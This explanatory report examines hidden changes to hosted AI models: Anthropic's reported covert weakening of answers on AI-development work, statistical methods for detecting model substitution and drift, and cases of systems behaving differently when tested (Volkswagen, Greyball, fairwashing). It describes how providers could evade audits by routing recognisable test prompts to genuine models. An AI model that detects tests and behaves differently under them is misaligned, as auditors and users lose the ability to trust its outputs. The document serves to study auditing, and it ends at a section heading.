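Anthropic set the limits because it thought Fable might speed up other developers who were building equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards, though it said it was uncertain how severe this risk was. Its terms of service already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but the people it most wanted to stop were also the most willing to break that rule.

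In a statement quoted by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, Anthropic gave a practical reason for hiding the safeguards. It said that people can probe visible safeguards, so these have to be robust, which takes time. It said it could target invisible ones more narrowly and release the model quickly with few false alarms.

The argument about probing has some merit. Suppose each rewording of a forbidden request has a 10 percent chance of getting past a filter. Someone who sees every refusal has an 88 percent chance of succeeding within 20 attempts, and knows when to stop. If the limit were invisible, they would get past the filter just as often but wouldn't know which answers to trust.

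A well-funded AI lab could probably find out, though, by running the code or comparing it with another model's output. A student or a small research group would find that harder, so the secrecy might have been least effective against the developers Anthropic was most worried about.

The argument about false alarms is also partly right. In the revised card, Anthropic admits that it prioritized robustness and coverage in the visible safeguards to launch quickly, and that it still had to improve their precision. In the company's runs of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 programming tasks, Fable's safeguards interrupted 20.9 percent of attempts, and Claude Opus 4.8 finished them. Interruptions were much rarer in ordinary use, with no fallback in more than 95 percent of sessions, according to early Anthropic data quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. These figures cover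 other restricted subjects too, so they don't measure how often the limits on AI development misfired.

But false alarms are worse when nobody can see them. A researcher who gets a notice can rephrase the question, complain or use another model, while one who unknowingly gets a deliberately weakened answer may spend days on it or publish a result that depends on it. Researchers also can't report a mistake they don't know about, so Anthropic would have lost its best source of information about how many mistakes it was making.

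Critics objected to different parts of the policy. Dean W. Ball, a research fellow, said it was "shockingly hostile" to degrade machine-learning work without telling the user, according to *Anthropic Reverses Course on Hidden AI Restrictions Following Developer Backlash*. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, argued in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic had legitimate reasons to restrict this work but hiding the restriction was a serious mistake. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, objected to the restriction itself. He proposed the opposite rule, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports, under which the lab with the best model would not use it for frontier AI development but everyone else could.

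The day after the release, Anthropic agreed to make the restriction visible to users. It apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" but kept the restriction. In its apps, flagged requests now go to an Opus model and the user sees a notice. The API blocks flagged requests and gives a reason, unless the developer has opted in to an automatic fallback, in which case the response records the fallback. Howard's objection applies equally to the old and new versions of the restriction.

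Anthropic had disclosed the hidden limits, but only in general terms. Readers of the card could learn that Anthropic weakened some answers, but not whether it had weakened theirs. Less than seven weeks earlier, Anthropic had said that it never intentionally degraded its models. The new policy made that statement out of date, so users who relied on it in June would have been wrong unless they had read the new card.

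Anthropic announced that it intended to weaken the answers, but its purpose is harder to establish. It told Fortune that it also wanted to stop foreign adversaries from eroding America's lead in AI, and pointed to the ban on building competing systems. Slowing rivals would also help Anthropic commercially, and all of these motives could be real.

### Telling the explanations apart

A worse answer from a hosted model could have any of the following causes, and identifying each one would require different records.

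| Explanation | Example | What would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Bug | The fault that deleted Claude's earlier reasoning | A faulty change in the firm's records, and a fix that restores the old behaviour |
| Announced change or default | The August version of GPT-5.6 Sol | A dated notice that matches when the behaviour changed |
| Experiment | The explanation attributed to OpenAI for Sol's hidden setting | The list showing which users the firm assigned to each version |
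| Safety rerouting | GPT-5.3-Codex requests sent to GPT-5.2 | The classifier's decision and the name of the model that answered |
| Cost cutting | None confirmed in these cases | Internal documents about why the firm made the change |

Fable's original limits belong beside safety rerouting, except that the model's name would have revealed nothing.

Unlike the other explanations, cost cutting is a motive, and a firm could act on it through several of them. It could announce a lower default to save money, or run an experiment to see whether customers notice a cheaper setting. Users who are told they got a different version as part of an experiment still don't know what the firm hoped to learn.

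The pattern of bad answers can help narrow down the cause. A safety filter that judges each request should react to the subject, while a change to save computing power might affect every subject and get worse at busy times. An experiment should divide similar accounts at random. Account-level safety checks make these causes harder to tell apart, because a flagged user may get a weaker model even for a harmless question. To that user, the safety measure would look much like an experiment or a change to save computing power. The quickest way to tell would be to check OpenAI's record of the flag.

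## Can outsiders detect a change in a hosted model?

Outsiders can detect many changes in a hosted model from its answers alone, for a few cents, but they can rarely tell what changed and almost never why. The most thorough tests compare the service with a copy of the model that the tester runs, which is possible only for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. For closed models such as Claude and GPT-6, an outsider can usually compare the service's answers only with its earlier ones.

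### Why one answer proves little

The same prompt can produce different answers because a language model picks its tokens partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely tokens. Firms that host open-weight models choose their own temperature, and some add a default system prompt or a penalty that discourages repetition, usually without documenting it. All of these affect the text even when the firm runs the model it advertises.

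Hardware adds smaller variations, because servers process several customers' requests together and the mix affects rounding in their calculations. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, repeatedly sent OpenAI's GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" over two weeks. The probabilities it returned for the next token kept fluctuating around their averages.

A tester has to compare the distribution of the service's answers with that of a reference. The tester starts by assuming that the two distributions are the same, and rejects that assumption only if they differ by more than chance would usually produce.

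Suppose a model asked for a number from 1 to 10 says 7 in 60 percent of conversations, and a cheaper substitute does so in 30 percent. A single 7 is weak evidence that the real model is running, because the real model is only twice as likely to say it. But if the tester asks in 50 separate conversations and flags a substitution when fewer than 23 answers are 7, the test will wrongly flag the real model about 2 percent of the time and catch the substitute about 99 percent of the time. A provider could still evade the test by using the substitute for only a tenth of requests. The share of sevens would then fall only to 57 percent, and the test would detect the substitution about 4 percent of the time.

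### Ranking answers against a local copy

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for open-weight models. The tester needs ordinary API access and a genuine copy of the model on their own computer.

1. The tester takes 100 prompts from real conversations, which a provider can't easily recognise as a test, and sends each one to the API once.
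2. The local copy answers each prompt 100 times.
3. The tester scores every answer by how far down the local copy's list of likely tokens its words fall, on a logarithmic scale.
4. For each prompt, the tester calculates what share of the local answers scored lower than the API's answer.

If the API serves the same model with the same settings, its answer is equally likely to fall anywhere among the local answers, so the 100 shares spread evenly between 0 and 1. If it serves something else, the shares tend to bunch together, and a standard statistical test measures how uneven they are.

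Zhu and colleagues varied the proportion of answers that came from an altered model from none to all, and averaged the test's power over that range. Average power was 86 to 90 percent when the alteration was a hidden prompt meant to disable the model's safety rules. Quantization, storing a model's weights less precisely to make it cheaper to run, was harder to detect. Average power was 39 to 64 percent for three models cut to 4 bits per weight. For two of them at 8 bits, it was about 5 percent, which is what a test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate would produce if nothing had changed.

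The test also requires the tester to match the provider's settings, which outsiders often don't know. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try it against a provider who knows the method and routes revealing prompts to the genuine model.

### Tracking the probabilities themselves

Some APIs return the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely candidates for each token, which contain far more information than the text alone. If one token's probability fell from 60 to 59 percent, a tester who saw only the text would need about 38,000 answers from before the change and another 38,000 from after it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the drop, with a 5 percent false-alarm rate.

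Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues used log probabilities to compare an endpoint (one provider's service for one model) at two different times. The tester repeatedly sends "x", requests a single token each time, and averages each candidate token's log probability over an earlier and a later batch. The tester then calculates the gap between each token's two averages and averages those gaps across tokens. To see whether chance could explain the result, the tester shuffles the readings between the batches many times and counts how often this produces an average gap at least as large.

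In trials on models with known alterations, the method could detect a change as small as one step of further training. Checking an endpoint every hour would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for an earlier test that used only text.

The main obstacle for outsiders is limited access. In one study, only 23 percent of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, returned log probabilities. Providers can also refuse requests for a single token of output. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API. Even with access, a test of the first token could miss a change that only made answers shorter.

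### Counting improbable answers

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) addresses the case where a provider substitutes a cheaper model for a small share of requests. The method needs the text of the answers and the weights of the advertised model. It distinguishes a substitute, which produces a few answers that are each very odd, from an honest change of settings, which shifts all the answers a little.

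The tester runs each answer from the API through a local copy of the model and calculates how surprising every token is, as the negative natural logarithm of its probability. A token with a 1 in 2 chance has a surprise of 0.69, and one with a 1 in 1,000 chance has a surprise of 6.9. The tester adds up the surprise in the answer, subtracts the total expected from the model's own probabilities, and divides by the standard deviation, so a typical answer scores near zero.

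The tester then finds the temperature at which the scores for the whole batch average as close to zero as possible, which removes much of the effect of honest settings, and counts the answers that still score above 3. To set a limit for this count, Mei and colleagues ran the genuine model under 16 to 19 plausible configurations and chose a number high enough to keep false alarms at about 5 percent or less in every one. The limit was between 5 and 8 answers out of 200.

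They tested this on two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it. The table gives the results for each main substitute when it received 10 percent of 200 requests.

| Advertised model and maximum answer length | Substitute | Power | Highest false-alarm rate at an honest endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 30 tokens | Previous release of the same size | 33% | 3.5% |
| Qwen, 400 tokens | Previous release of the same size | 69% | 0.2% |
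| Gemma, 30 tokens | A related model, Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 89% | 0.3% |
| Gemma, 400 tokens | A related model, Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 100% | 6.9% |

Power was at least 69 percent in 13 of the 16 combinations of substitute, model and answer length. The false-alarm rates come from 26 endpoints that Mei and colleagues classed as honest. When they adapted the rank-based test to allow for the same range of honest settings, it had no power against 10 percent substitution in the short-answer trials. They had an interest in their own method performing better, but it makes sense that a test of the whole batch would be less effective when 90 percent of the answers are genuine.

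API-TAIL cannot reliably detect a substitute that writes very much like the advertised model. When the substitute was the previous Qwen release, served from its developer's own platform, and the answers were long, statistical power never exceeded 7 percent, even with 400 requests and 25 percent substitution.

A test can also wrongly flag an honest provider if the tester hasn't allowed for one of the provider's settings. Qwen's developer appears to penalise repetition, and if API-TAIL's plausible configurations had not included such penalties, it would have flagged the developer's own endpoint in 27 percent of audits with short answers. API-TAIL did flag a provider that openly adds its own system prompt, in 79 percent of audits with short answers and 99 percent of those with long ones.

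### How many requests are enough?

Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, worked out how many requests a tester needs to catch partial substitution. Their method, IRIS, asks a model for random numbers or strings and learns which responses are typical of it. They call a response a "tell" if it is too unusual for the advertised model. If a single tell is enough to raise the alarm, the number of requests is

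m = ln(1/δ) / (εq)

- m is the number of requests to the suspect service.
- δ is the acceptable chance of missing the substitution.
- ε is the share of requests that go to the substitute.
- q is the chance that a response from the substitute is a tell.

If a provider sends 10 percent of requests to a substitute model, and 30 percent of the substitute's responses are recognizably not from the original, each request has a 0.1 × 0.3 = 3 percent chance of revealing the substitution. The chance that m requests all fail to reveal it is 0.97 to the power m, which is slightly less than e to the power −0.03m. To have a 5 percent chance of missing the substitution, a tester needs ln(20)/0.03, or about 100, requests. If the provider substitutes only 1 percent of requests, the tester needs about 1,000.

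The formula assumes that the genuine model almost never produces a tell. To keep the false-alarm rate at 5 percent over 100 requests, tells can appear in at most about 1 in 2,000 of its responses. If they appeared in 1 in 100, an honest provider would fail the test 63 percent of the time. Confirming that tells are as rare as 1 in 2,000 would take about 6,000 responses from a trusted source without a single tell.

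If the original model sometimes produces the same telltale outputs as the substitute, the tester has to check whether those outputs appear more often than usual. When the two models are hard to distinguish, the number of requests needed grows with 1/ε², where ε is the share of requests sent to the substitute. Halving that share then quadruples the number of requests needed, whereas it would only double if the original never produced those outputs.

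Requests must also be independent. They were not during Anthropic's misrouting bug of 2025, because the routing tended to send requests from one session to the same servers. A hundred requests from one session could therefore all have gone to unaffected servers. A provider that recognises requests for random strings as tests can also send them to the genuine model, and then the test won't detect the change however many requests are sent.

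Zhang, Zhang and Qin tested IRIS on simulated mixtures of real responses from 17 models, using the more cautious count of tells. With 30 percent of responses substituted and 80 requests, IRIS detected the substitution 85 percent of the time on average, with a false-alarm rate of 1.7 percent. These figures exclude 54 of the 272 possible model pairs, many of them closely related, because the models were too hard to tell apart.

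### Substitution and drift

*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) distinguishes substitution, where a provider serves a different model from the one it names, from drift, where the provider keeps changing the system behind a name but regards it as the same model. Drift can come from new weights, system prompts, safety filters, software or hardware. It is often routine maintenance, but its effects can be large. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively agreeable, then reversed it within four days. The model was called GPT-4o throughout, so researchers who had tested it days earlier couldn't tell whether their results still applied.

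Even a model name that includes a date doesn't guarantee a fixed system. OpenAI attached a code called a system fingerprint to some API responses to identify the configuration that produced them. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these codes between March and May 2026 under six model names, always using the same prompt, settings and account. They received between 37 and 223 different codes for each name. The most common code for the steadiest name, a version of GPT-4o dated May 2024, appeared in only 18.8 percent of its responses.

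This is good evidence that the configurations varied, but OpenAI doesn't document exactly what the codes mean, and many of the differences may have had no effect on the answers. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues found no changes at 19 OpenAI endpoints in the second half of 2025. But they flagged only large, sudden jumps, so they could have missed a constant rotation between slightly different configurations.

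Substitution and drift also call for different tests. A test for substitution should ignore small variations and compare the service with a trusted example of the named model. Drift testing needs to catch those variations, using the service's own past answers as the baseline. It therefore can't detect a substitution that happened before the tester started recording.

Monitors take longer to detect small changes in a model than large ones. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes a monitor that checked a model every hour while testers altered the model. The monitor flagged almost every alteration at the next check, but took 18 checks to flag a cut in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

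### Closed models have no independent copy

The rank-based test and API-TAIL both need the model's weights, so neither works on a closed model. A tester can instead use the developer's official API as the reference, which is enough to check a reseller.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of whether a reseller is serving the model it claims to offer. The test uses five questions that ask a model to choose from a short list, such as letters, numbers or colours. The researchers put each question to a reseller 50 times and compared the results with 1,000 stored answers from a trusted source, usually the official API. For the four models they examined most closely, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, the test was correct more than 99.5 percent of the time and cost 0.3 to 4.8 cents.

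But Miao and colleagues also found that changing the settings could make the test fail even when the model was the same. The web page that people used to check GPT-6 Astra relied on a similar method, so it probably has the same weakness.

Outsiders can't use reference outputs from the official API to check whether OpenAI or Anthropic is serving the model it promised, because the same company produces both the reference and the outputs being tested. They can only look for changes in the outputs over time.

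Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, found a way to detect changes using few tokens and no log probabilities. They set the temperature to zero, so that a model should always choose the most likely token, and searched for prompts on which two tokens are almost tied for most likely. Tiny variations in the calculation make the answer alternate between the two, but even a slight change to the model can break the tie, so that one of the answers stops appearing. They found such prompts for about three-quarters of the 131 endpoints they searched.

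If a model is equally likely to give either of two answers to a prompt, three requests will all return the same answer 25 percent of the time. The researchers therefore combined several prompts and counted only changes that lasted at least four days.

### What audits of real providers found

Most published audits have examined resellers and firms that host open-weight models, so they provide little evidence about the leading developers' own services. Their main finding is that unexplained changes are common. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. When they asked providers about some of the earlier changes, Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it made changes regularly. Fireworks and xAI didn't reply.

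Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. In one of them, the host Together AI redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different one with 14 billion. Together AI had announced this substitution in its public changelog, but a customer who never read the changelog might not have known.

The strongest signs of deception come from unofficial resellers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, identified 17 that offered models such as GPT-5 in countries where the developers don't sell them, and found 187 academic papers that had used these services. They tested 24 endpoints from three resellers with a program that guesses a model's identity from its answers, and 11 failed. Two endpoints sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. In trials with known models, the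 program wrongly flagged 3 percent of honest cases. At that rate, 24 tests would produce fewer than one false alarm on average.

In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) audited ten commercial services that resell access to several developers' models. They reported silent model substitutions, bills that didn't match the advertised prices, and poor memory in long conversations. To test memory, they told the model a preference, changed it halfway through a 25-turn conversation, and asked for it at the end. A service that quietly discards part of the conversation to save money could fail this test even if it provides the right model.

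### A difference is not a downgrade

Honest providers often differ measurably. Zhang, Zhang and Qin compared the same open-weight model across providers and could distinguish 14 of 15 pairs of providers. They attributed the differences to quantization and low-level software. Some differences are trivial. In an audit by Zhu and colleagues, an older test that compares text character by character flagged one provider in every trial because the provider left out the space at the start of each answer. After they restored the space, the test flagged the provider in 21 percent of trials.

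The resellers' results show that a model's identity and its quality are only loosely connected. Four of the 11 failed endpoints most resembled a larger or newer model than the one advertised, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. A reseller would be unlikely to make that swap to save money, so the program may have misidentified these models, perhaps because closely related models are hard to tell apart. All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the identity test, but their accuracy on medical exam questions was only about 37 percent, compared with 84 percent for Google's own API.

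A tester can show that a service has become worse only by grading its answers to tasks that people care about. Intent is harder to show, because a reseller might knowingly sell a fake, misconfigure its servers, or buy from a supplier that is cheating, and the answers could be identical in all three cases. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues therefore call the mismatched products deceptive claims without saying that the operators meant to deceive.

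### Changes that an API test misses

An API test bypasses the app and its harness, so even a perfect test would have missed the 2026 faults in Claude Code. Short test prompts would also miss a fault that appears only late in a long session. A tester could run the app itself, but it would then be hard to distinguish a change to the model from the effects of app updates, stored memories and changing tools.

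A provider can also make a change for only some customers, through an experiment, a regional rule or a safety flag on an account. Ristea and Mavroudis used one American account, which suited measuring variation over time but couldn't reveal differences between customers. They suggest that testers vary their accounts and locations, partly so that providers can't recognise them. Testers would need the provider's cooperation to prove which configuration produced an answer.

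If a change affects 1 percent of accounts at random, the calculation behind the IRIS formula implies that a tester needs about 300 accounts to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one affected account. With a single account, the chance is 1 percent, however many requests the tester sends.

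## When do a firm's own records mislead?

A firm's server-side records are often the best evidence of what its system did, but they can mislead even if nobody forges them. The records can be wrong, or the system can behave differently for inspectors. A firm can also give researchers incomplete data, change the system during their study, or choose its answers to an audit to look fair.

### The case for trusting them

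Server-side records cover users who never complain, and they can show causes that users can't see, such as how much Claude reasoned before each wrong answer.

Falsifying records can also be a crime. In 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies over cheating on American emissions tests and agreed to pay $2.8 billion, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Pleads Guilty in Connection with Conspiracy to Cheat*. At sentencing, the department said one of the felonies was obstruction of justice, because the company had destroyed documents about the scheme.

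This threat is strongest where the law requires a record. The conspiracy charge rested partly on false statements in documents that the Clean Air Act required Volkswagen to file or keep. No such law covers a game publisher that releases charts from its own experiment, as Activision did. Even honest records cover only what a firm chose to measure. Anthropic's tests, for example, missed faults that its users had noticed.

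### The Post Office's missing money

In 1999 Britain's Post Office began installing an accounting system called Horizon, which the technology company Fujitsu built and ran. Sub-postmasters, who run local branches under contract, used it to record sales, withdrawals and cash deliveries. Horizon then calculated how much cash and stock a branch should have. If the branch had less, the Post Office generally held the sub-postmaster liable for the difference.

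Between 2000 and 2013, the Post Office prosecuted sub-postmasters and their staff in England and Wales, using figures from its Horizon system as proof that money was missing. Many hundreds of people in the UK were wrongly convicted, and thousands were held responsible for losses that weren't real, according to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025). Some Fujitsu employees had discovered before the launch that Horizon could show false gains and losses. Sub-postmasters began complaining almost as soon as they had the system, but the Post Office maintained that Horizon's data was always accurate.

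About 555 people took the Post Office to court. In *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"*, the High Court judge Fraser (2019) found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls on numerous occasions. The Post Office's own expert accepted that there was strong evidence of at least 12 bugs with a lasting effect on branch accounts. Some bugs went undiscovered for years. Fraser described the version of Horizon in use until 2010 as "not remotely robust".

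A system that is nearly always right can still cause many of the shortfalls that people dispute, although the Post Office had argued that Horizon was extremely unlikely to be the cause of one. Suppose that each month, out of every 10,000 branch accounts, a bug creates a false shortfall in one and theft creates a real shortfall in another. Horizon would be correct for 99.99 percent of the accounts, but half the shortfalls it showed would be false.

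Fraser also found that Fujitsu staff could insert, change or delete transactions in a branch's accounts without the sub-postmaster knowing, and that an inserted transaction could look like the sub-postmaster's own. Staff used one powerful type of access 2,175 times between 2009 and 2019. Fujitsu's witnesses described this as support work but gave little detail. The records didn't provide it either, because Fujitsu kept no logs of such access before 2009, and until July 2015 the logs showed only when someone had logged on and off. The absence of recorded tampering was therefore no evidence that none had happened. Fraser concluded that remote access had sometimes affected branch accounts, not that anyone had used it to steal.

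Sub-postmasters could do little to check the figures. They could see their own transaction logs for only 42 days, later 60. Horizon had no button for disputing a figure, and a branch could not open for the next trading period until the sub-postmaster had completed a statement based on Horizon's numbers. A completed statement was therefore mostly evidence that the sub-postmaster wanted to keep the branch open, even though it looked like agreement with the figures.

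Fujitsu kept better records in a sealed audit store, including the keys pressed in each branch, but the Post Office often relied on simpler management reports in disputes. Fujitsu charged hundreds of pounds for each audit request beyond a yearly allowance, which may have discouraged the Post Office from asking.

In October 2012, management data indicated that the sub-postmaster in the village of Lepton had reversed a customer's £76.09 phone bill payment. He paid the Post Office the money but denied reversing the payment, and he hired a forensic accountant because he feared for his reputation. A Fujitsu engineer then checked the audit data, which showed that he was right. Fraser noted that if the sub-postmaster had paid without disputing the record, the Post Office would have kept money it was not owed.

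The case gives reason both to trust and to doubt server-side records, since one set of records cleared a man whom another had wrongly blamed. Fraser thought it was common sense to consult the audit data in any serious dispute. But sealing a record only prevents later changes and doesn't correct errors already in it. The audit store also had some gaps and duplicates.

Fujitsu's records of its own faults were unreliable too. In 2001 its staff described one problem as "clearly a bug in the Supplier's Code", but later closed the case as an "Administrative Response". Anyone who counted bugs by these labels would have undercounted them, and Fraser rejected a Fujitsu summary based on the labels.

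Fraser did not decide who at the Post Office knew about the bugs. The inquiry has since concluded that a number of employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known that the original system could make such errors. It has not yet published the detailed evidence, and its chair said in July 2026 that the remaining five volumes were still some months away (Williams, 2026, *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*).

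Courts in England and Wales have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. The UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) asked for views on this rule. The rule is especially hard on defendants when the other side holds the records they would need to challenge it.

### Cars that were clean only in the laboratory

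Horizon's records were wrong about what had happened. Volkswagen's test results could be accurate and still mislead, because its diesel cars behaved differently during a test than on the road.

American regulators measured emissions in a laboratory, where a car runs on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds. Volkswagen's software detected the test from the steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure, according to the violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. It turned the emission controls fully on for the test and reduced them in normal driving. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, a group of polluting gases, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

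*EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (Yacobucci, 2015), a briefing for Congress, explains how the official checks missed the cheating. Carmakers had to test some of their own cars after selling them, and the EPA tested a few dozen more each year in its laboratory. Neither programme found a problem. More tests of the same kind would not have helped, because the software would have recognised those too. The European Union relied more on government testing before cars went on sale, but it also missed the cheating.

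Researchers at West Virginia University exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating by driving the cars on ordinary roads. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit, had commissioned them to test a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5. The Volkswagens far exceeded the emissions limits, but the BMW could meet them, so the technology for a clean diesel car evidently existed.

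The road tests established the effect but not the cause. Volkswagen at first blamed a software problem and said a voluntary recall would fix it. Further investigation by regulators made that harder to believe. They demanded an explanation, and in September 2015 the company admitted to the device, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. The admission, and later the guilty plea, established intent. The American cases involved nearly half a million cars, and Volkswagen had reportedly installed the software in 11 million worldwide.

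### Greyball and the officials who couldn't get a ride

Uber used a tool called Greyball to mislead certain people about its service. In December 2014, Uber began operating in Portland, Oregon, without the city's permission, and city officials tried to catch its drivers by ordering rides. Greyball could identify accounts that probably belonged to officials from their location near enforcement agencies or from their credit cards (Fortune, 2017). It then cancelled their requests or showed no available cars. It could also show them a fake version of the app with "ghost cars", according to the City of Portland's *Audit recommendations resonate in wake of Uber news* (2017).

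Over two weeks in Portland, Uber blocked 17 accounts, 16 of them belonging to government officials, and denied 29 ride requests. The Portland Mercury reports that one account made 26 of those requests. That official had some reason to be suspicious, but a shortage of drivers would have looked the same on the screen. If a friend with no connection to the city government had got a car from the same spot at the same time, a shortage would have been a much weaker explanation.

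Nobody outside Uber proved what was happening until March 2017, when the *New York Times* revealed the tool, drawing on current and former employees and internal documents. The city then investigated, and the Portland Bureau of Transportation's *Greyball Audit Report* (2017) confirmed how Uber had used the tool there. The city found no sign that Uber had used Greyball in Portland after the company began operating legally in April 2015. Uber said Greyball also protected drivers from people who wanted to harm them. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why nearly all the blocked accounts in Portland belonged to officials.

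Greyball also shows a limit of the 2015 audit that found no fake cars on Uber's map. The audit did not use officials' accounts, so it could not rule out that Uber showed a fake map to people it wanted to avoid.

### The data Facebook gave to researchers

Researchers who study a platform with the firm's help depend on it to supply the right data. Social Science One, a partnership between academics and Facebook that began in 2018, gave approved researchers figures on how people viewed and shared links. In August 2021 Facebook published a report on its most widely viewed content in the United States. Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino compared the report with the researchers' figures and found that they didn't match.

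Facebook then told the researchers that the American figures had left out about half of its users there, those whose political leaning it couldn't detect. It apologised and blamed a technical error.

Suppose unreliable websites made up 6 percent of the links seen by people in the data and 2 percent of those seen by the people left out. If both groups saw equally many links, the true figure would be 4 percent, but every researcher using the data would have found 6. A larger sample of the data wouldn't have helped, because it would have been missing the same people. There is no good evidence that Facebook left them out on purpose, and making its users look more political than they were would not obviously have helped the company. Giglietto caught the error only because Facebook had published a second set of figures.

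The other dispute concerned an experiment during the 2020 US election. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta to give some consenting users a chronological feed for three months, while others kept the usual ranked one (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, 2023). On Facebook, people with the chronological feed saw about two-thirds more content from untrustworthy sources. The change did not significantly affect how polarised their opinions were.

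But Meta had introduced emergency measures to reduce misinformation around the election. In a 2024 letter to *Science*, which had published the study, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues reported that the share of misinformation in users' ranked feeds had fallen by about 24 percent from early November, in the middle of the experiment. They argued that readers could wrongly conclude that Facebook's normal ranking was good at limiting misinformation.

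Guess and colleagues stood by their results in a published reply. They had compared the two feeds as they were during the study and had cautioned in their paper that the results might differ under other conditions.

Because Guess and colleagues assigned people at random, the emergency measures don't invalidate the comparison for those months, but they do make it a poor guide to normal times. If the measures had cut untrustworthy content in the ranked feed by 24 percent throughout the experiment and hadn't affected the chronological feed, then without them the chronological feed would still have contained more of it than the ranked feed, but only about a quarter more instead of two-thirds. This estimate probably overstates the effect of the measures, since the fall began partway through. We can't tell from these figures whether a normal ranked feed would have changed people's opinions.

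### The bouncer problem

Some firms explain individual decisions to users, for instance by telling them why they saw an ad. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares such a firm to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour. The bouncer won't admit this and may blame their shoes instead. Someone who is wearing the wrong shoes can't tell from that explanation alone whether it is the real reason.

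A computer can do the same thing systematically. Suppose a lender secretly refuses anyone over 60 who has less than £10,000 in savings, but approves younger people with the same savings. When a 62-year-old with £8,000 applies, the lender refuses and cites a made-up rule that everyone needs £10,000. The explanation fits the applicant's savings and the decision, and it doesn't mention age.

Le Merrer and Trédan prove that a user can never expose this trick from a single explanation, because there is always a rule that gives the same answer in that case without using the forbidden information. For any yes-or-no decision, half of all possible rules that ignore this information give that same answer.

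Two applicants could expose the lender by comparing results. If a 49-year-old with £8,000 in savings and otherwise identical details gets a loan, low savings can't be the full reason for refusing the 62-year-old. Le Merrer and Trédan call this an incoherent pair. One such pair proves that the lender uses information it claims to ignore, provided the lender answers consistently and didn't change its rules between the two applications.

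Decisions that depend on details a lender might want to hide are hard to find. Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 small neural networks to judge credit risk from the records of 1,000 German bank customers. They then swapped such details in the records of customers not used in training. Swapping employment, age, foreign status, and sex and marital status together changed 4.25 percent of the decisions on average. Swapping only sex and marital status changed 0.27 percent.

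At those rates, a tester would need about 106 pairs in the first case and 1,700 in the second to have a 99 percent chance of finding an incoherent pair. Le Merrer and Trédan give higher figures, 160 and 2,555. Either way, an ordinary customer is unlikely to send that many applications, and a service could block anyone who tried. Finding no incoherent pair doesn't prove that a service is fair.

### When the answers themselves are fake

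Paired tests fail if the firm recognises the auditor and changes its decisions as well as its explanations. Suppose a lender approves 60 percent of men and 40 percent of women with similar finances. An auditor submits 100 male and 100 female profiles. The lender spots them, refuses ten of the men it would normally approve, and approves ten of the women it would normally refuse. The auditor finds a 50 percent approval rate for both groups, while the lender treats real customers as unequally as before. Researchers call this kind of deception fairwashing.

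The lender changed only 20 of its 200 answers, but an auditor may still be able to detect the changes. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) proposes that auditors use cases to which they already know the right answer. If an auditor knew which applicants had repaid similar loans, they could check whether the lender's answers were less accurate than expected. Here, the changes could lower accuracy by as much as ten percentage points. The auditor has to keep these cases private, since a firm could prepare fair and accurate answers to a public set. Even with private cases, a firm could hide a small bias among the mistakes that any honest lender would make.

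*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024), by Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, describes another approach, based on cryptography. A firm publishes a cryptographic commitment, a short code that ties it to one exact model and set of training data. It can later prove that an audit result came from that model without revealing the model. This would stop a lender from substituting a fairer model for the audit, but only if customers could also check that the decisions about them came from the committed model. The proof also can't show that the data was accurate. An accounting system like Horizon could have proved that it had followed its program exactly, even though the program had bugs.

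### Checks that are harder to fool

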